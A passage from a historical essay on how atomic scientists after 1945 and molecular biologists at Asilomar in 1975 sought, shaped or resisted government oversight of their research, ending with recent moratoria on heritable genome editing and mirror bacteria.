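Franck and colleagues applied this reasoning to Japan. If the United States destroyed a city without warning, other nations would be unlikely to trust it when it proposed to abolish such weapons. They therefore recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. For readers who thought an agreement was hopeless, they argued that an arms race would begin as soon as the bomb became public, so the United States should keep it secret for as long as possible and use the time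 to build up its lead. They pointed out that this argument had nothing to do with sparing Japanese lives.

They expected that after the first demonstration other nations might need "three or four years to overcome our present head start" and eight or ten to draw even. The first estimate was very good, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. The second was about right for technology, but not for numbers of bombs. The Soviet Union tested a 1.6-megaton hydrogen bomb in November 1955, just after ten years, but the United States still had many more weapons.

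Some of the reasoning behind the estimates was also right. The Soviet project did get uranium from Czechoslovakia, as well as from East Germany, and prospectors later found more in Central Asia. But the scientists did not mention espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in the same month as the report. Without him the test would probably have come later, even though Soviet physicists had to check everything he told them. Still, the Met Lab scientists were far closer than President Truman. According to Melillo's *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans*, Truman told J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, in October 1945 that he thought the Soviets would never build a bomb.

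Franck and colleagues made only preliminary suggestions about how international control might work. An international board could station agents at uranium mines and ration the ore so that no country had enough to make bombs, but this would also rule out nuclear power. Alternatively, though this required more trust, countries could produce as much as they liked while the board tracked every pound of uranium. The scientists insisted on real controls in either case, because no nation could "stake its whole existence on trust into other nations' signatures".

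The report did not change the course of the war. Arthur Compton, the director of the Met Lab, forwarded it with a note that Byers reads as an attempt to weaken its effect. Four days after his note, a panel of scientific advisers that included Compton, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence advised that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Army censors later inked out some of the report's sentences.

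### The fight over the May-Johnson bill

The scientists had much more influence over legislation. On 3 October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill, drafted with the War Department's help, to govern atomic energy in peacetime. It would have given a new commission sole custody of all raw materials, plants, equipment, technical information and patents connected with producing fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. A full-time administrator and a deputy would have run the commission day to day, and both could have been military officers under certain circumstances, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

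Accounts of the penalties for breaking the secrecy rules differ, but in all of them a physicist could have gone to prison for years for sharing secret information with a colleague. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, and the museum gives five years and the same fine. Garisto (2021), in *December 1945*, gives ten years and $10,000.

Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings. Many scientists at the Met Lab and at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, objected to it. They had put up with military control during the war but saw no reason for it in peacetime. Los Alamos was divided, partly because many people there were loyal to Oppenheimer. On 16 October the physicist Willy Higinbotham wrote from Los Alamos to the Chicago group that there was "no unanimity of opinion here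 yet".

The split followed rank fairly closely. In an undergraduate history thesis, *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, Drueding (2004) notes that the people missing from the scientists' movement were mostly laboratory leaders who already advised the government. Oppenheimer and Fermi could expect officials to consult them whatever the bill said about the commission's powers, but a 28-year-old chemist at Oak Ridge could not. Of 23 delegates at the movement's Washington office in November 1945, only six were 35 or older.

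Until October these scientists had stayed quiet in public because the War Department had asked them to show "the greatest possible reserve". They began to speak out because of how May handled his bill. His committee in the House of Representatives allowed one day of hearings, on 9 October, and heard mainly from supporters of the bill such as General Leslie Groves, the military head of the Manhattan Project. Szilard and others went to Washington to protest against what they called an abuse, and May added a second day.

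At the second hearing, Szilard and Herbert Anderson testified against the secrecy bill, which they feared would keep young scientists out of the field. Szilard had spent five years trying to get physicists to keep secrets, and Anderson, as a graduate student in 1940, had held back his doctoral thesis at Szilard's request. Szilard's position was more consistent than it seems, because in 1940 physicists had decided among themselves which papers to withhold, for fear of Nazi Germany, and could still share results with one another. Under the bill, officials would decide and prosecutors would enforce the decision. The Chicago and Oak Ridge scientists pointed out in a petition that the commission could also use its security rules to hide its own actions from critics.

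By the end of October the main Manhattan Project sites had agreed to send representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week. The local groups formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which had one small office and one secretary. FAS's own later account, *President's Message*, says that about a thousand scientists took part in the organizing and that Newsweek called them the "reluctant lobby". They wined and dined politicians, wrote articles and gave talks. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of labor unions, supported them. Time's *The Atomic Age* reported that some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security regulations to force a showdown.

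The bill stalled, partly because Senator Arthur Vandenberg held it up with a parliamentary maneuver. Truman withdrew his support before the end of November. A special Senate committee under Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, then spent several weeks learning nuclear physics from its scientific adviser, Edward Condon. On 20 December McMahon introduced a rival bill that gave control to five civilian commissioners and let people share basic scientific information freely. Ten weeks after the movement had started lobbying, it had a bill with nearly everything it wanted.

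### What Congress passed

Congress changed the McMahon bill a lot before passing it. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada seeking atomic secrets, and Congress lost much of its interest in openness. Opponents began to treat scientists who objected to the changes as possible spies. Congress dropped the whole section on sharing basic science from the final version, according to *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed*, a history by the Y-12 weapons plant at Oak Ridge. To satisfy the military, the Senate added a Military Liaison Committee with members from the War Department and the Navy.

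Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army on 1 January 1947. The Act created a legal category, "restricted data", which covered nearly everything about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power. People later called such information "born secret" because it was secret from the moment anybody thought of it, even a professor with no government contract, unless the commission released it. The Act also restricted sharing nuclear technology with other countries, including Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Anybody who wanted access to restricted data had to pass an FBI investigation. A person who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty if a jury recommended it.

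The commission also owned all fissionable material and the plants that produced it, so no private company could build a nuclear power station. Congress relaxed this monopoly in 1954 by allowing licensed private reactors.

The National WWII Museum's account counts the Act as a success for the scientists and says that restrictions on sharing knowledge were relaxed. It is fair to call the Act a success, since civilians ran the commission, one of its first five members was a Manhattan Project physicist, and it funded a system of national laboratories. But the claim about restrictions is too generous, because the wartime restrictions were part of an emergency program and the Act made similar ones permanent. The scientists got the civilian control they wanted, but not many of the limits they sought on what the commission could forbid. Issues in Science and Technology adds that the secrecy system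 strained relations with Britain and cut off legitimate research without preventing the Soviet bomb.

### Owning the dangerous plants

Most people in the movement cared more about international control than about any American law. Drueding describes international control as the goal the scientists most wanted and least understood how to pursue. They also disagreed about what it meant. Some wanted to put atomic energy under the United Nations, but Harold Urey, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, concluded in November 1945 that only a world government with an inspection service and its own armed force would be enough.

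The most detailed plan came from inside the government. In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, the undersecretary of state, which handed the work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. Three others were business executives, and the fifth was Oppenheimer, who had stayed out of the movement. He taught the others nuclear physics, supplied most of the ideas and wrote much of the plan, which the movement took up.

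According to Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants began with an earlier proposal to rely on inspection. Countries would run their own nuclear plants and promise not to make bombs, and international inspectors would check that they kept the promise. The consultants thought this would fail for several connected reasons.

A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make most of what a bomb needs. An inspector would therefore have to judge what the plant's government intended to do with the product, and the government could change its mind the following year. Countries would also have good reason to build as many plants as the rules allowed, in case the agreement collapsed. Inspectors would also need to know as much as the engineers they were watching, but few talented scientists would want a career checking other people's work.

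The consultants proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should own or lease the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every dangerous plant itself. They defined "dangerous" to cover mining the raw materials, enriching uranium, making plutonium in quantity and researching atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still carry out safe activities, such as using radioactive materials in medicine and running small research reactors on fuel that the Authority had treated to make it hard to use in a bomb.

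This made cheating much easier to recognize. Under an inspection treaty, inspectors who found a national government running a uranium enrichment plant would have to prove that it was for bombs. Under the Authority, the plant would be a violation whatever its purpose, because no government would be allowed to run one. The Authority would also attract good scientists, since it would be doing the most advanced work in the field. It would spread its plants among many countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have a clear warning and plants of their own.

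The consultants did not say how to punish a country that cheated, which was a serious gap in the plan. The United States would at first keep its bombs and the knowledge of how to make them, then hand them over in stages as the Authority took shape. The consultants left the timing of this changeover to later negotiation.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet refusal

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch kept the Authority but loosened the idea that it should own all the mines. He wanted definite punishments for violators and insisted that no country should be able to veto them. Under the UN charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council, including the United States and the Soviet Union, can block any enforcement action. Baruch thought a treaty would be worthless if the violator could veto its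 own punishment. He presented the plan on 14 June 1946.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, which only the United States had, and would discuss controls afterward. He also refused to give up the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but a plan to control Soviet uranium could not work without Soviet consent. The talks continued until 1948 without an agreement.

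Some of the Soviet objections had a real basis. Under the American plan, foreigners would have surveyed and controlled Soviet mines while the United States still had a stock of bombs. A Western majority could have voted to punish the Soviet Union, and Moscow could not have stopped it. In July 1946, soon after the talks began, the United States also tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific. Soviet officials therefore had some evidence for suspecting that the plan was a way to preserve the American monopoly.

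According to the review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, Stalin would have rejected the plan even without Baruch's change to the veto. He wanted a bomb because he feared that the United States would use its monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement. He had ordered a crash program in August 1945, seven months before the consultants finished their report. Many critics have blamed Baruch for the plan's failure, but if the review is right, the scientists' original version would have failed too, although perhaps with less bitterness.

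Melillo puts more of the blame on the scientists. In February 1946 Higinbotham, by then chairman of the federation, asked the advertising industry's public service council to run a campaign for world control of atomic energy. The scientists had reason to want one, since only 17 percent of Americans in an October 1945 poll wanted the UN Security Council to control the making of atomic bombs. From late summer, radio stars such as Bob Hope broadcast the campaign's messages on their programs. Listeners heard that ignorance was a "keg of dynamite" they were sitting on, and that they should read newspapers and form discussion groups. Nobody told them what policy to ask for, and the scientists never raised enough money to print a pamphlet that would have explained more.

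Melillo thinks a better campaign might have pushed Truman to negotiate further. The campaign does sound poor, but it is hard to see how a better one could have mattered much, since American voters could put pressure on Truman but not on Stalin. Szilard did try to reach Stalin, with a public "Letter to Stalin" on how he could break the deadlock. He published it in a magazine because he could not get permission under the Logan Act, which bars private citizens from negotiating with foreign governments. He said he wrote out of deep concern about worsening relations between the two countries.

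A much narrower international body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, opened ten years later, in 1957. President Dwight Eisenhower had proposed to the UN in December 1953 that governments contribute fissionable material to an international agency, which would make it available for peaceful purposes. The agency promotes civil nuclear technology and inspects plants and materials to check that countries do not divert them to weapons. It owns no mines and runs no power stations. If a country breaks the rules, the agency can report it to the Security Council, where the veto still applies. Governments thus ended up with a form of the inspection system that the consultants had rejected in 1946. AI companies that cite the agency as a model are citing a different body from the one the scientists asked for.

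### Guilt, fear and free research

The press at the time often attributed the scientists' activism to guilt. *Time* called them "the world's guilty men". The best-known evidence is Oppenheimer's remark to Truman, when they met on 25 October 1945, that he felt he had blood on his hands. Truman was disgusted and later called him a "cry-baby scientist". In 1947 Oppenheimer said that physicists had "known sin". He explained in 1965 that he had meant the sin of pride, of thinking that they knew what was good for humanity.

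Oppenheimer is a poor guide to the movement's motives, however, because he wasn't in it and supported the bill it was created to defeat. Remorse over the bombing cannot have started the scientists' discussions. The Franck Report came two months before Hiroshima, and Byers traces the Chicago discussions back to 1944, drawing partly on Alice Kimball Smith's history of the movement, *A Peril and a Hope* (1965). Remorse did bring in more people later. In *Scientists in Politics* (1968), which Garisto quotes, the historian Donald Strickland says that the atomic scientists reacted to the use of the bomb "first with elation and then with remorse", and that they felt a civic duty to educate the country.

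The documents support fear of an arms race much better as a motive. Franck and colleagues wrote that they lived with a vision of Pearl Harbor "repeated in thousandfold magnification" in every major American city. Eight months later, Higinbotham likewise wrote to the advertisers that there was no defense against atomic weapons and that the United States could not keep the science secret for long. The scientists said this in secret, before they had a public reputation to protect, and kept saying it afterward.

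The scientists also openly sought to protect their own work. In April 1945 Franck had written that secrecy would become "intolerable" if it set scientists' consciences against their oath of silence. The Franck Report asked for as much freedom in peaceful research as the world's safety would allow. The 1945 campaign was partly about working conditions, and the May-Johnson bill alarmed many scientists who had never joined a political group before.

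Professional interest does not explain everything the scientists asked for, though. Franck and his colleagues were prepared to ration uranium even if this meant giving up nuclear power, which would have been the most valuable peacetime use of their discovery. The movement backed an Authority that would have taken the most interesting parts of nuclear physics away from every national laboratory. If the scientists had only wanted to be left alone, they would have fought the May-Johnson bill and stopped there. Unlike Insull or the owners of large radio stations, they also had no competitors for the rules to shut out.

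The scientists were less reliable on politics than on physics. The Franck committee wrote that its members did "not presume to speak authoritatively" on national and international policy, but most of its report was about policy. They knew how long another country would need to make a bomb, and their technical forecast was excellent. But they had no special knowledge of Stalin, and they wrongly thought that only a lack of trust, not a lack of desire, stood in the way of an agreement.

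### The investigations

Strickland called the movement "the first large confrontation of scientists and politicians in American history". Taking part hurt some scientists' careers. In summer 1946 the National Committee on Atomic Information, which the movement had set up to educate the public, fired its head, Daniel Melcher. The committee denied that politics was the reason, but according to Drueding, FBI documents show that its executives wanted to remove any possible communist influence. From 1947, scientists who had been active in the movement or in other left-wing causes found it harder to get the security clearances they needed for their jobs.

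The FBI and the House Committee on Un-American Activities, which investigated alleged communists, pursued members of the federation and leaked selected allegations about them. Lawyers for the accused often could not see the evidence, because the government said releasing it would endanger national security. The best-known target was Condon, who had taught physics to McMahon's committee and by then directed the National Bureau of Standards. The House committee accused him of associating with spies. Nobody proved anything against him, but he remained under suspicion for the rest of his career.

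The federation's members became careful, and it asked them in internal memos to label their public statements as scientific fact or political opinion, a distinction that the movement had mostly ignored in 1945. By 1950, as Drueding recounts, political and financial troubles had more or less ended the movement, although the federation survived. Oppenheimer had stayed out of the movement, but in 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that the younger scientists had lobbied for, revoked his security clearance after an inquiry in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb counted against him.

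## Did the biologists of Asilomar want government oversight?

In 1974 a group of molecular biologists called for a pause in some of their own experiments. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the agency that paid for most American biomedical research, to set up a committee and write guidelines. They did not ask Congress for a law, and when politicians proposed one, many biologists fought it. Szilard had asked physicists to keep quiet about their results, but the biologists stopped certain experiments and explained why publicly.

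### Joining DNA, and what could go wrong

Recombinant DNA work depends on enzymes that cut DNA at particular places. In 1972 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, and her colleague Ronald Davis found that one such enzyme leaves "sticky" ends, which bond with any other DNA that the same enzyme has cut. A second enzyme seals the joint. A researcher can splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the foreign gene whenever it divides, so biologists call the method gene cloning. By October 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had cloned a frog gene with Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

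The usual host was *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg's laboratory had planned to give it DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. When Mertz described the plan at a summer course in June 1971, Robert Pollack, the cancer researcher who taught it, called Berg to object. Pollack feared that bacteria carrying tumor genes could escape, settle in people's intestines and spread cancer. Berg was indignant at first, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), but after talking to other scientists he shelved that part of the experiment.

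Biologists also worried about making bacteria that antibiotics could not kill, or giving harmless bacteria the ability to produce toxins. Nobody knew how likely any of this was, but laboratory habits were not reassuring. Fredrickson (1991) writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that researchers handled viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug to protect them. After a first conference on laboratory hazards in January 1973, Berg had his staff tested for antibodies to SV40. All had been exposed to the virus, although none had fallen ill.

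### What Berg's committee asked for

In June 1973 Boyer told a conference in New Hampshire how easily the new method joined DNA. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg. He gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. Norton Zinder, a geneticist at Rockefeller University, told the group that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments.

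The group published its letter that July, with Cohen and Boyer among the signatories. It made four requests:

- Scientists everywhere should voluntarily defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.
- They should think carefully before joining other animal DNA to the DNA of plasmids or bacterial viruses.
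- The director of the NIH should appoint a committee to assess the hazards and write guidelines.
- Scientists should hold an international meeting early in 1975.

Only the third request was for government action. The NIH already awarded grants on the advice of committees of scientists, so Berg's group was asking for a kind of body that biologists knew and trusted. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that everybody kept to the moratorium.

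### The meeting at Asilomar

About 150 scientists met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. About 90 were American, and the rest came from 12 other countries. Berg chose whom to invite. Most worked in universities or public institutes, but Fredrickson's list of participants includes employees of the drug companies Merck and G.D. Searle, and of General Electric. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

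David Baltimore of MIT, one of the organizers, opened the meeting by excluding military uses and the genetic engineering of humans from discussion. He thought the ethics and politics of these subjects would get in the way of a technical discussion of accidents. The organizers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the control of research, but did not. The activist group Science for the People argued in an open letter that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate this work alone, but the conference did not formally discuss the letter.

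Leaving out military uses may have been a serious mistake. According to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), Soviet molecular biologists had agreed to develop biological weapons in exchange for more funding, and the Soviet delegates at Asilomar "played dumb". In *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, Cobb (2025) thinks the conference would have understood this threat better if Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, had been there. But the Soviet delegates seem very unlikely to have admitted anything if asked.

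The scientists spent most of three days on technical talks and disagreed about nearly everything. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, had signed Berg's letter but now wanted to end the moratorium. Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist, worried that strict recommendations might end up "crystallizing into legislation". On the third evening a panel of lawyers told the audience that the public would insist on a say, and that scientists could be liable for injuries. One lawyer suggested that the secretary of labor might have final authority over the scientists' rules. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to unite and show that they could finish what they had begun.

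The organizers stayed up that night writing a statement, and the conference approved it at noon the next day. Only four or five people voted against it, including Watson, Lederberg and Cohen. Cohen protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording.

The statement matched precautions to estimated risk. The NIH later worked out the details in four levels of physical containment, which the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes. P1 was ordinary good laboratory practice. P2 added a few precautions, such as avoiding sprays and mists. P3 required lower air pressure inside the laboratory so that air would flow in and not out. P4 required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving, like work with the most dangerous known germs.

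Researchers also used biological containment, which Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, had promoted at Asilomar. This meant working with bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do little harm. At the lowest level researchers used K-12, a standard strain of *E. coli* that does not readily colonize the gut. At the next level they used a weakened form, of which only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside. The highest level also required tests in which the weakened bacteria were fed to animals. Researchers could look up a planned experiment to see which kind of laboratory and which type of bacterium it required.

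### Rules attached to grants

The NIH committee first met the day after the conference ended and adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. Donald Fredrickson, then the NIH director, wrote the 1991 essay, so it is partly an account of his own work.

The guidelines were not law, but the NIH could enforce them by stopping scientists' grants, and university biologists could do little without grants. The NIH punished one well-known violation by Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, who used recombinant DNA to treat two patients abroad without permission in 1980. LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH committee, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the penalties affected Cline's existing grants and his chances of new ones for three years.

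A company that took no federal money could ignore the guidelines. Critics had pointed out this gap before the NIH issued them. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded, and the drug company Eli Lilly were among the companies that later sent their plans to the NIH committee voluntarily.

Even scientists whom the guidelines did cover sometimes broke them. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a UCSF researcher, began cloning the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified for use. His colleagues discovered the mistake on 4 February and kept working with the clones for several weeks before destroying them. The story became public through rumors and reporters' questions. An observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory, also at UCSF, wrote that among the young scientists racing to clone insulin "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

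### Cambridge decides for itself

Public controversy continued after Asilomar. According to Time's *Doomsday*, newspapers responded with alarming headlines, and one critic compared the biologists to arsonists who had formed their own fire brigade. On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a crowded hearing on Harvard's plan to build a recombinant DNA laboratory. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed quarreling with Harvard, wondered aloud about Frankenstein's monster.

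On 7 July 1976 the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It later extended the moratorium by four months. It also set up a review board of residents, including a physician, a nun who worked as a nurse, and a clerk at a company that made typewriter ribbon. None of them had done biological research, Cambridge Day reports. They visited laboratories, heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and staged a debate between Baltimore and George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the work.

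The board unanimously concluded that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. In February 1977 the council put nearly all its recommendations into an ordinance. *DNA Is Here to Stay*, in The Harvard Crimson, reported that Vellucci proposed a complete ban, lost, and then voted for the ordinance, making the decision unanimous. The National Library of Medicine is therefore wrong that no local controls on recombinant DNA became law in the 1970s.

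The ordinance improved on the NIH guidelines in that it could cover companies as well as universities, because it rested on the city's legal powers and not on grants. By 1981 Cambridge councilors were arguing about who should pay for enforcing it against private industry.

Harvard and MIT lost seven months of research to the city's deliberations, and the Harvard biologist Thomas Maniatis moved his work to a laboratory in New York state. But a group of ordinary residents listened to the evidence and reached a moderate decision, which many biologists had not expected.

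### Kennedy's commission

The biologists were more worried about Congress. Edward Kennedy, who chaired the Senate's health subcommittee, proposed a national commission of 11 members, most of them not scientists, that would license research facilities. Members of Congress had introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA by 1978. Representative Richard Ottinger of New York proposed punishing violators of the NIH guidelines with prison and fines of up to $50,000.

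Many of the people who had called for the moratorium now lobbied against these bills. Berg told Congress that controls on "the content and methods of scientific enquiry" would discourage young people from entering the field. At a Senate hearing, Zinder raised fears of political control. He also lobbied against a restrictive bill in New York, which the governor vetoed in summer 1977 on the grounds that it limited academic freedom. Watson opposed any legislation.

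Harvard, though, had become determined to get federal standards, mainly because of its trouble with Cambridge, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. A national law that preempted local ones would have spared universities a different set of rules in every city. Harvard could therefore oppose Kennedy's commission and still want a federal law.

There was also a good practical objection to writing detailed safety rules into law. The 1976 risk estimates were guesses, and Congress would be slow to change rules based on them. Berg was furious about a California bill that would have permanently fixed rules at least as strict as the NIH's. But legislators could avoid this problem, as the Cambridge City Council had done by tying its ordinance to the NIH guidelines "or any amendment thereof", so that the city's rules would change whenever the NIH's did.

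Kennedy's bill failed for several reasons. He put off action on it in September 1977, and the legislation eventually died in a House committee. Victor McElheny, a journalist who had covered Asilomar, partly blames animosity between the committee's chairman and the chairman of the subcommittee drafting the bill (*Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*, Xconomy, 2015). Distillations gives more weight to opposition from scientists, which led Kennedy to withdraw his support. The evidence of danger was also getting weaker. The lobbying mattered, but may not have been enough on its own.

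### Why the NIH relaxed the guidelines

In 1977, experts meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the *E. coli* strain K-12 was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut germ. Two British scientists had presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 was a low risk, but the conference moved too fast for participants to absorb it. Biologists then discovered that animal genes contain stretches, called introns, that a cell must remove before it can use the gene to make a protein. Bacteria lack the machinery for this, so an animal gene that got into *E. coli* by accident would probably do nothing.

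In February 1978 Berg drafted a revision of his 1974 letter. He wrote that more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA had given "no indication of harm to humans or the environment", and that this had "strikingly altered our assessment". He never published the draft, because the threat of legislation was already fading. The studies were weaker evidence than they sound, since many took place under the precautions whose need was in question. The findings about K-12 and introns were better evidence, because they explained why the feared accidents were unlikely even if bacteria escaped.

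The NIH loosened its rules at the end of 1978 and moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level in January 1980. Some of the Asilomar organizers then wanted to abolish the NIH committee and make the guidelines voluntary. Distillations writes that the guidelines became voluntary in 1981, but Walters says that Fredrickson resisted the proposal, keeping the committee and relaxing the rules further. Fredrickson wrote in 1991 that the guidelines still governed the research.

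Berg was less sure about the moratorium than his later reputation suggests. In March 1977 a television interviewer asked whether he regretted it. He said it had been right "in that time and place", but that he did not know what he would do if he had to decide again. He became proud of Asilomar as he grew older, though he admitted that "we bungled things".

### A patent in the middle of the moratorium

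A patent application by Stanford was another problem for Berg and his colleagues at Asilomar, although most participants did not know about it. In May 1974 The New York Times had published an article by McElheny about the frog experiment and the prospect of bacteria making insulin. Niels Reimers, who managed Stanford's inventions, read it and persuaded a hesitant Cohen to seek a patent. Cohen formally described the invention to Stanford on 24 June, a month before the letter he had signed appeared in print. Stanford applied for the patent in November 1974, during the moratorium and three months before Asilomar.

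Berg knew about the application and had doubts about patenting academic work. On 10 February 1975, two weeks before the conference, Reimers reported on a discussion with Stanford biochemists about how it would look to seek a patent while telling other scientists to "go slow". Yi, drawing on Cobb's earlier work, says Berg feared that publicity about the patent would derail the discussion of safety. Robert Helling, a co-author who objected to being left off the patent, asked Cohen about it at Asilomar, but Cohen refused to discuss it.

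Cohen said he would not profit personally and the money should go to the university. He later argued that the patent would make research safer, because Stanford could require companies that licensed it to follow the NIH guidelines. This would have helped close the gap in the guidelines, but a patent holder who earns money from licenses has little reason to refuse one. Reimers had conceded in August 1974 that the main safeguard was scientists' own responsible conduct.

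Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech in April 1976, two months before the NIH guidelines came out. The guidelines required a P4 laboratory for cloning the natural human insulin gene, but did not place the same restriction on genes that chemists had built from scratch. Genentech therefore hired chemists to build one, and in 1978 it produced human insulin in bacteria before its rivals.

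Commercial motives do not explain how the moratorium began. Berg shelved his experiment in 1971, before anybody had an easy way to clone genes, and Mertz refused to continue work that might have made her the first to clone one. The two deferred categories also included work on antibiotic resistance, which was Cohen's own field. Money more plausibly helps explain what happened after 1975. Cohen campaigned against legislation while his patent application was pending. He stayed out of Genentech because a business role would have hurt his credibility, but he advised another biotechnology company, Cetus.

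### Restraint, or keeping control?

Luis Campos, the historian who led a 50th-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, told participants that people remember the 1975 conference in three competing ways. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* lists them as a model of responsible self-governance, a needless blow to science, and an elitist exercise that shut others out. Watson held the second view and in 1977 called the affair "hopelessly overblown", though he was judging the moratorium with knowledge that nobody had in 1974.

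The case for the first view is that the scientists gave up things they valued. Baltimore set aside some of his polio research. Berg lost the chance to be the first to clone animal genes, and for several years he spent much of his time on the controversy instead of in his laboratory. Walters estimates that the conference and the NIH committee together set the field as a whole back by two or three years at most.

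Several scholars who study science and politics prefer the third view. Sheldon Krimsky showed how the organizers narrowed the agenda to laboratory accidents. Only biologists could answer the question of how to contain bacteria, and the discussion no longer covered whether anybody should engineer genes at all. In *Molecular Politics*, the historian Susan Wright studied how scientists, companies and other groups competed to control the technology. Yi cites her when he argues that pressure for deregulation and private ownership helped to relax the guidelines. In a 2025 essay excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Benjamin Hurlbut argues that scientific self-regulation secured scientists' autonomy in the short run but made the public distrust them.

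Berg later wrote of fears that a public debate would place "crippling restrictions on molecular biology", in a passage quoted in *Trust in Science*, an article on the ethics of gene editing. The lawyers' warnings at Asilomar also made the participants more eager to agree on rules before others wrote them.

But avoiding legislation was probably not the biologists' main aim when they published the letter in 1974. Few politicians had heard of recombinant DNA, and the letter and the conference helped to cause the hearings and bills that followed. The scientists also lost some of their control in late 1978, when the NIH director, after prodding from the secretary of health, added nonscientists to the committee. This gave outsiders some of the influence that Kennedy's commission would have given them, but not its legal powers.

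The first view fits the years up to Asilomar better, and the third fits the years after it. The biologists accepted real limits on their work and wanted a government agency to manage those limits, provided the agency funded their research and listened to them. They did not want oversight by people who might say no for reasons other than laboratory safety. What happened in Cambridge suggests they were too pessimistic about such people.

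### Genome editing and mirror life

Later biologists have asked governments for more. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, a change they could pass on to their own children. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called in Nature for a moratorium on using heritable genome editing to create children. They wanted governments to pledge not to allow it for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Each country could then decide for itself, but only after giving public notice, consulting other countries and establishing that its society broadly agreed.

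Governments have not adopted this joint pledge. Many countries ban heritable editing under their own laws, and since 2015 a clause in US federal spending laws has stopped regulators from considering applications to try it. As of 2026 the restrictions are still national, so a scientist who wants to avoid them can look for a country with weaker rules.

The second warning concerned "mirror" bacteria, which nobody has yet made. Many of life's molecules come in only one of two mirror-image forms, and a mirror bacterium would consist of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to build mirror cells, warned in the journal Science that such a bacterium might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which recognize germs partly by the shape of their molecules. They recommended that nobody create one unless strong evidence showed it would be safe,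 and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. They invited governments to help work out rules but did not propose a particular law. Participants in the 2025 meeting at Asilomar discussed mirror bacteria and issued appeals about them, according to MIT Media Lab's *Kevin Esvelt and the Spirit of Asilomar*. In 2026 the effort to prevent mirror bacteria still depends mainly on researchers and funders holding back voluntarily.

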